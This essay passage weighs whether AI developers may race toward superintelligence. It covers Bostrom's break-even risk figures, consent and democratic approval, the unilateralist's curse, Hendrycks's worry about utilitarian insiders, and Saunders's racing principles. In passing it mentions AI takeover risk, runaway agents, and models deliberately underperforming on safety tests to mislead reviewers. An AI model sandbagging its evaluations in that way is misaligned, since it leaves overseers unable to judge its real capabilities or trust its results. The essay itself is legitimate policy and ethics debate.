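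In his simplest calculation, Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. Launching it then lengthens the average person's life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. The calculation doesn't include rivals, because it compares launching superintelligence with never building it. Bostrom also sets future generations aside and says that the analysis doesn't by itself imply any policy.

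The answer depends heavily on who is asking. Bostrom grants that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. His formula gives the following break-even risks:

| Years left without superintelligence | If success adds 20 years | If success gives 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 99.6% |
| 40 | 33% | 97% |
| 60 | 25% | 96% |

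If success adds only 20 years of life, a 50% risk of extinction is a good bet for someone with five years left and a bad one for someone with sixty. Both would gain at any risk below 25%, but their interests conflict between 25% and 80%.

These figures also assume that people want as many expected years as possible. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, and his later models allow for this. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström expects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000.

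Average life expectancy also ignores how the deaths come about. A machine that killed nine people in ten, chosen at random, and let the rest live for 1,400 years would raise everyone's life expectancy from 40 years to 140. It would pass Bostrom's simplest test, but hardly anyone would think that this entitled its owner to switch it on.

The surgery comparison also counts against a developer that hasn't asked for consent. Suppose a patient has an 18% chance of dying without an operation and a 15% chance with it. She understands the figures and refuses. A surgeon who sedates her and operates anyway wrongs her, even if she wakes up cured. Doctors did not always see it this way. According to Hugging Face's *From Hippocrates to AI* (2025), the Hippocratic tradition advised physicians to "conceal most things from the patient", and the Nuremberg Code set new standards of consent after the medical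 atrocities of the Second World War.

Surgeons may operate on an unconscious patient without asking if she would die before she could answer, relying on what she would probably want. A developer could claim the same permission if a rival were going to release a deadly system tomorrow. But most of the people endangered by AI could be asked, and companies have been discussing this danger in public for years.

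Actual consent would help a developer's case far more than good odds would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*, Kant used the old legal maxim that a willing party is never wronged to argue that only the united will of the people can make laws. If everyone freely agreed to the gamble, they would waive their right against it, and the race argument would hardly need premise 5.

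Correctly predicting that people would agree to a risk doesn't remove their complaint if it is imposed without asking them. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has started to lift and asks the family in the back whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The suggestion is mad, but the driver does ask. If he had guessed that they would say yes and accelerated, they could complain even if he had guessed right. Predicted agreement is still evidence that the gamble is fair. This gives a reason to accept a lower ratio of averted to imposed risk than we would demand from someone who sacrifices one person for others.

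Predictions are also least reliable when the alternative is foreign domination. In the earlier example, racing cut the chance of domination by 15 percentage points and added 5 points to the chance of extinction. Someone who thinks domination is half as bad as extinction should accept that trade, while someone who thinks it is a fifth as bad should refuse. Neither is mistaken about AI, and a developer can't learn which view is more common by studying its own models.

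### Vetoes, votes and polls

A surgeon can respect one patient's refusal and operate on the next, but no one can exempt a single person from a risk of human extinction. If everyone on Earth had a veto and a one-in-a-million chance of using it, about 8,000 people would still object.

Häggström doesn't ask for everyone's consent, because he thinks individual vetoes would amount to a ban on any large project that affects many people, and would have halted the technological progress that has made the world richer. But he accepts Sven Ove Hansson's point that calling anything less than an individual veto "informed consent" would be inappropriate, since people would have no right to opt out. The closest comparison he finds is geoengineering, in which a few countries might alter the climate for everybody.

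He asks instead for democratic approval, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Writing in August 2025, he saw no sign of either. He adds that developers would need such approval even if nobody died, because they expect their systems to transform work and the rest of society. In *Full speed ahead!* he requires approval from a solid majority of the world's population and calls Bostrom's silence about consent "shockingly elitist".

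Some defenders of AI would reply that holding back on building it also affects people without their consent, since many will die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. But a person doesn't normally need your permission to refrain from doing something dangerous on your behalf. A government that banned other people from building AI would need authority to do so, which is one more reason to want a vote.

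If 60% of people vote for racing, the other 40% have not waived their rights, so the developer still infringes them. Majority approval can make the decision legitimate, meaning that the right people made it by a fair procedure, but the averted risk still has to be large enough to justify infringing the minority's rights. American voters also cannot consent for the 96% of people who live elsewhere. No institution could hold the worldwide vote Häggström wants, although a treaty between many governments would come closer to it than a decision by one company's board.

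Voters would also have to understand what they were approving. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* argues that informed consent is impossible for AI that changes how it works over time, because nobody can know at the outset what they are agreeing to. The article also observes that people seem able to give informed consent in other situations despite the same ignorance. Patients joining a trial of a new drug, for instance, can consent to an unknown risk if the doctors are honest about how little they know. Voters could do the same if companies were equally honest.

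The polls Häggström cites suggest that many people would not approve. He writes that a "silent majority", at least in the West, supports braking the race to superintelligence. His two sources are a September 2023 Vox article about American opinion, whose headline reports "a firm 'no thank you'" to AI smarter than humans, and a February 2025 Time article, which reports that the British public wants stricter AI rules than its government does.

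Both polls predate the runaway agents of 2026, and wanting to slow down doesn't settle the race argument. Someone might want all companies to slow down and still prefer that the careful one keep going if the others won't. To test the argument, a pollster would have to ask something like, "If a less careful company would otherwise build it first, should a more careful company build an AI that might kill everyone?" The pollster would also need to state both risks, ask people in countries outside the race, and check whether mentioning a joint pause changed the answers.

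A developer that relies on predicted agreement is claiming that people would accept the risk it imposes on them. If most people say they want the race to slow down, the developer needs better evidence for that claim than its own sense of what is good for them.

### Judging one's own emergency

At present, the developer decides whether the risk it averts is large enough to justify the risk it imposes, and small errors in its own favour can change the answer. Suppose the true risk is 10% from its own system and 20% from its rival's, so that it averts at most twice the risk it imposes. If the developer estimates its own risk at 5% and the rival's at 30%, it will believe the ratio could be as high as six.

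The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one will build a deadly system because of an honest mistake. If ten companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that they are justified in building one, there is about a 65% chance that at least one company will do so. Philosophers call this problem, in which the most mistaken party decides for everyone, the unilateralist's curse.

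The industry's history gives some reason to worry about this. As Häggström summarises it, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's founders had a similar aim but distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic and then xAI grew out of distrust of OpenAI. Each group may have been sincere, and one may even have been right, but the result was four companies competing with each other.

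Developers who sincerely believe in their case also have other motives. In testimony to Canada's Parliament, published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger said that developers are driven partly by the thought that somebody else will do it and partly by "the desire to make tons of money", and that some want AI to replace humanity. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition motivate Dario Amodei more than profit does. Outsiders cannot verify this guess, and it would be unfair to reject a company's estimate merely because its chief executive is ambitious, but that ambition is a good reason for someone else to check the estimate.

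The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks the problem goes beyond self-interest. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 9 September 2026), he argues that many influential people at AI companies are utilitarians who want to maximise the total wellbeing of all sentient beings, including AIs. If AIs could get much more pleasure than humans from the same resources, their utilitarianism would favour giving the resources to AIs, even at humanity's expense.

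Hendrycks fears what these people would do if they had to choose between guaranteeing human survival and preserving the chance of a universe full of blissful AIs, though he doesn't claim that they want humans to die out. If the public voted to keep humans in control, some utilitarians might see the vote as a terrible loss of future wellbeing and release an AI capable of overturning it, accepting that this could eventually lead to extinction. He calls it "profoundly undemocratic" to let a view that most people reject guide the technology.

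His evidence about what people at the companies would do is fairly weak. Much of it is friendships, marriages and past links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good. He also relies on researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. That estimate is one person's impression and doesn't show who would act on such a belief.

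Hendrycks is right that values can affect the calculation as much as facts do. A developer who thought that happy AI successors would make up for nine-tenths of the loss of humanity would treat a 10% risk of extinction like a 1% risk, though everyone else would still face 10%. Threshold deontologists would also object that creating blissful AIs provides a benefit rather than averting a catastrophe.

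A commenter on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a forum post about the essay, objected that Hendrycks assumes impartial utilitarianism is wrong because he dislikes its conclusions, and noted that slave owners would have disliked its conclusion about slavery too. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't give a utilitarian the authority to risk other people's lives. Abolitionists didn't need the slave owners' consent because the freedom at stake belonged to the slaves, but a utilitarian who imposes AI risk would be endangering people whose consent nobody has sought.

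Hendrycks suggests that once AI can do more of the research, the government may be able to block the influence of utilitarians within AI companies. Outside review would be better, because it would catch bad estimates from people of every philosophy without anyone having to investigate what employees believe.

### Saunders's principles and the tenfold margin

William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years working on alignment, published *Principles for the AGI Race* in 2024. It sets out rules for people who think they may have to race. He wanted the rules to work even if the people following them were biased, misinformed or deliberately misled.

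His first principle is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority the circumstances allow. At a minimum, the decision should involve people with no conflict of interest. He would not rely only on those who stand to gain money or power, and he doubts that people who have spent years making a system safe can think critically about its dangers.

His second is not to impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Benefits of 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, but ten times might be if the developer were confident that its figures weren't wrong by a factor of ten.

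Commenters on *Principles for the AGI Race* argued that requiring a project to avert ten times the risk it imposes was probably too strict. One imagined an American project with an 8% chance of causing an AI takeover and a Chinese project with a 50% chance, as estimated by independent experts with access to both. If the Chinese project would otherwise win, the American one would avert about six times as much risk as it imposed. The tenfold rule would still forbid it, and everyone's risk would be 42 percentage points higher.

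This is the strongest case in the debate for a lower threshold, and Saunders replied that he no longer endorsed a tenfold margin measured in percentage points of existential risk. He instead wanted something more like a 95% chance that the decision was beneficial on balance, after allowing for bias.

The new test is still demanding. In the invented race, racing lowers the total risk only if the rival has more than a 75% chance of succeeding alone. The careful developer would have to be 95% sure of this, and few companies know a competitor that well. But the test depends only on the developer's confidence, not on the size of the benefit. A developer that was certain of averting 1.1 times the risk it imposed would pass. Anyone who believes in a right against risk would want the developer to show both that it is probably correct and that the benefit is large.

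Another commenter proposed judging the process instead of a number, by asking how many people without conflicts of interest had studied the decision and how much they agreed. If the evidence were public and researchers around the world mostly thought the precautions would work, the commenter would be content to proceed after first trying for a deal with China. If only company employees and about ten hand-picked government advisers had studied it, the commenter would start to wonder whether their own side was in the wrong.

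### What an honest claimant would owe

A developer that sincerely believes the race argument should want others to be able to check it. It could begin by publishing the four figures the ratio depends on: the danger of its own system, the danger of the rival's, its own chance of winning, and the rival's chance of succeeding if the developer stayed out. Each would need a range and an explanation. Most would be rough, but without even rough figures, a company can't know that it is averting more risk than it imposes.

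The quality of the evidence matters as much as the figures. Saunders ranks evidence from mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible for AI, down to "vibes". He considers it unacceptably dangerous to rely on a patch that stops one harmful behaviour when the developers don't understand what caused it. Häggström warns that safety tests can mislead if a model deliberately underperforms on them, so outside reviewers would need to see more than test scores.

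Reviewers also need to hear from employees who disagree. Saunders recounts that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who criticised it could lose vested shares worth millions of dollars. OpenAI has since taken steps to undo this under internal and external pressure. Under the old terms, it could have dismissed a safety adviser who opposed a release, and the adviser could have lost those shares by telling the public why.

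Broad review has its own dangers. One commenter on Saunders's principles thought that public pressure leads organisations to do public relations instead of telling the truth, and another would focus on keeping people informed rather than giving them authority. These are good reasons to choose reviewers for their knowledge and independence instead of their popularity, but they don't justify leaving the decision with the company.

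The developer should also write down in advance what would make it stop. Saunders suggests two conditions: a lead so large that going faster is unnecessary, and a change in the developer or its rivals that makes the developer's victory less valuable. He also says developers should keep accurate information about their rivals, so that they don't race against an imagined competitor. He doesn't think it is enough to fear that China might be ahead, or to guess roughly how fast it can build data centres.

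Finally, a developer that says it races only because others would not stop has good reason to support rules that would make them stop. Saunders judged the companies by this standard in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill that required developers of the most powerful models to report on their risks and precautions and protected employees who raised concerns. An early version also created a Frontier Model Division, a public body that could advise the state's attorney general but not impose fines.

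Anthropic successfully pushed to remove that body, arguing that its mandate was too vague and that it might harm smaller companies or hold back innovation. Anthropic later said that the amended bill "presents a feasible compliance burden". Saunders thought a responsible company would have tried to improve the body instead of removing it, and he considered OpenAI's outright opposition much worse. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

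A company can oppose a badly written law in good faith, and Amodei's 2026 proposals go well beyond what SB 1047 would have required. But a developer that says competition forces it to endanger everyone loses that excuse if it then opposes a workable rule that would also bind its competitors.
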